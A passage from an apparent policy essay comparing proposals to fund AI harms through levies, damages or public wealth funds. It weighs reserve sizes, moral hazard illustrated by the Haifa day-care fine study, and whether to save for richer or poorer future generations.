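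The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. VentureBeat (2025) reports that it would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models and what the models were designed to do.

| Proposal | Source of money | What later generations get, and by what rule |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, 2020 | Part of very large profits | No fixed share |
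| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Half the shares of AI companies | Yearly payments, because the fund may not sell its shares |
| OpenAI's wealth fund, 2026 | Undecided | Possibly a share of returns, with no rule yet |
| Anthropic's accounts, 2026 | Undecided | An account for each child at birth |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025, and CLAIM Act draft, 2026 | Damages from companies | Only what they win in court |
| SAFE AI Act draft, 2026 | Damages and penalties from companies | Safety standards for whoever is alive, and damages if they win in court |
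| RISE Act, 2025 | None | No payment, and possibly a weaker right to sue |

Sanders bases his claim on the human work that went into AI, and the two companies base theirs mostly on jobs and inequality. None of these plans would set money aside on the grounds that AI endangers later people.

### Money that nobody spends

In the worked example, the fund would hold $10 billion after 20 years. Congress might leave it untouched, as it has left the $51 billion for nuclear waste, or find another use for it.

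An AI fund arguably doesn't need to hold as much as a nuclear waste fund, because engineers can start fixing software now, while nuclear operators had to save for work that was decades away. A fund that kept five years of expenses in reserve would hold about $3 billion, and the levy could fall to around $600 million a year once the reserve was full. Future AI users would then pay for future repairs, which departs from the principle that those who created the problem should pay for it, but this is better than requiring full funding if that would keep the programme from starting.

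### Paying for permission

A company that pays for a risk may come to feel entitled to impose it. In an experiment in Haifa, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A 1 percent AI levy would be a very low price for imposing AI risk, worth $15.6 billion against an expected loss of $100 billion.

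The American nuclear waste fee came with a contract that made taxpayers liable for spent fuel the government failed to collect. An AI levy with a similar contract would make the public responsible for released model weights. The law should therefore state that paying the levy does not transfer responsibility or give a developer the right to release a model. In Sweden, an operator that has paid all its fees into the waste fund still needs the regulator's permission to run a reactor.

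Governments can also become dependent on the money. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a public stake would give the government an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* also warns of perverse incentives when government joins company boards. A public stake may appeal to the companies too. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation.

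Sanders has tried to prevent this. His bill bans bailouts, and the fund's representatives on company boards could put public safety ahead of profit. But if the yearly payments did reach $1,000 a person, a lasting 10 percent fall in AI share prices would cost every American about $100 a year. A government that wanted to halt a dangerous training run would have to explain that loss to voters. A levy spent on defensive work is safer in this respect because it doesn't send payments to the public.

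The objection is weaker against a levy added to safety rules. AI companies already impose risks on outsiders without paying into a fund, so a levy alone would not legalize anything. The danger is that legislators would accept payment instead of limits. Some already support a similar exchange in the RISE Act, which offers protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure.

### Descendants who may be rich

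If AI goes well, people in 50 years may be far richer than people now, and taking money from the present to give to them would be unfair. If it goes badly, they may be much poorer. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that they are ten times as rich as us and a 1 percent chance that they are a tenth as rich. Economists often assume that a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, handing over a dollar in 50 years does

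0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.2

times as much good as spending it on someone today. At 2.5 percent interest the dollar grows to $3.44 in the meantime, which raises the figure to 0.68. Half of that comes from the 1 percent case, in which the fund is least likely to survive. If it doesn't survive, the figure drops to 0.34.

The objection therefore holds against saving money to hand out later, at least with these numbers. It is much weaker against prevention, because wealth can't recall a published model or bring back people killed in an attack, and a richer society has more to lose. Growth does weaken the case for paying in advance for the second 20 years of defensive work, because richer people with better tools could probably secure their own software cheaply.
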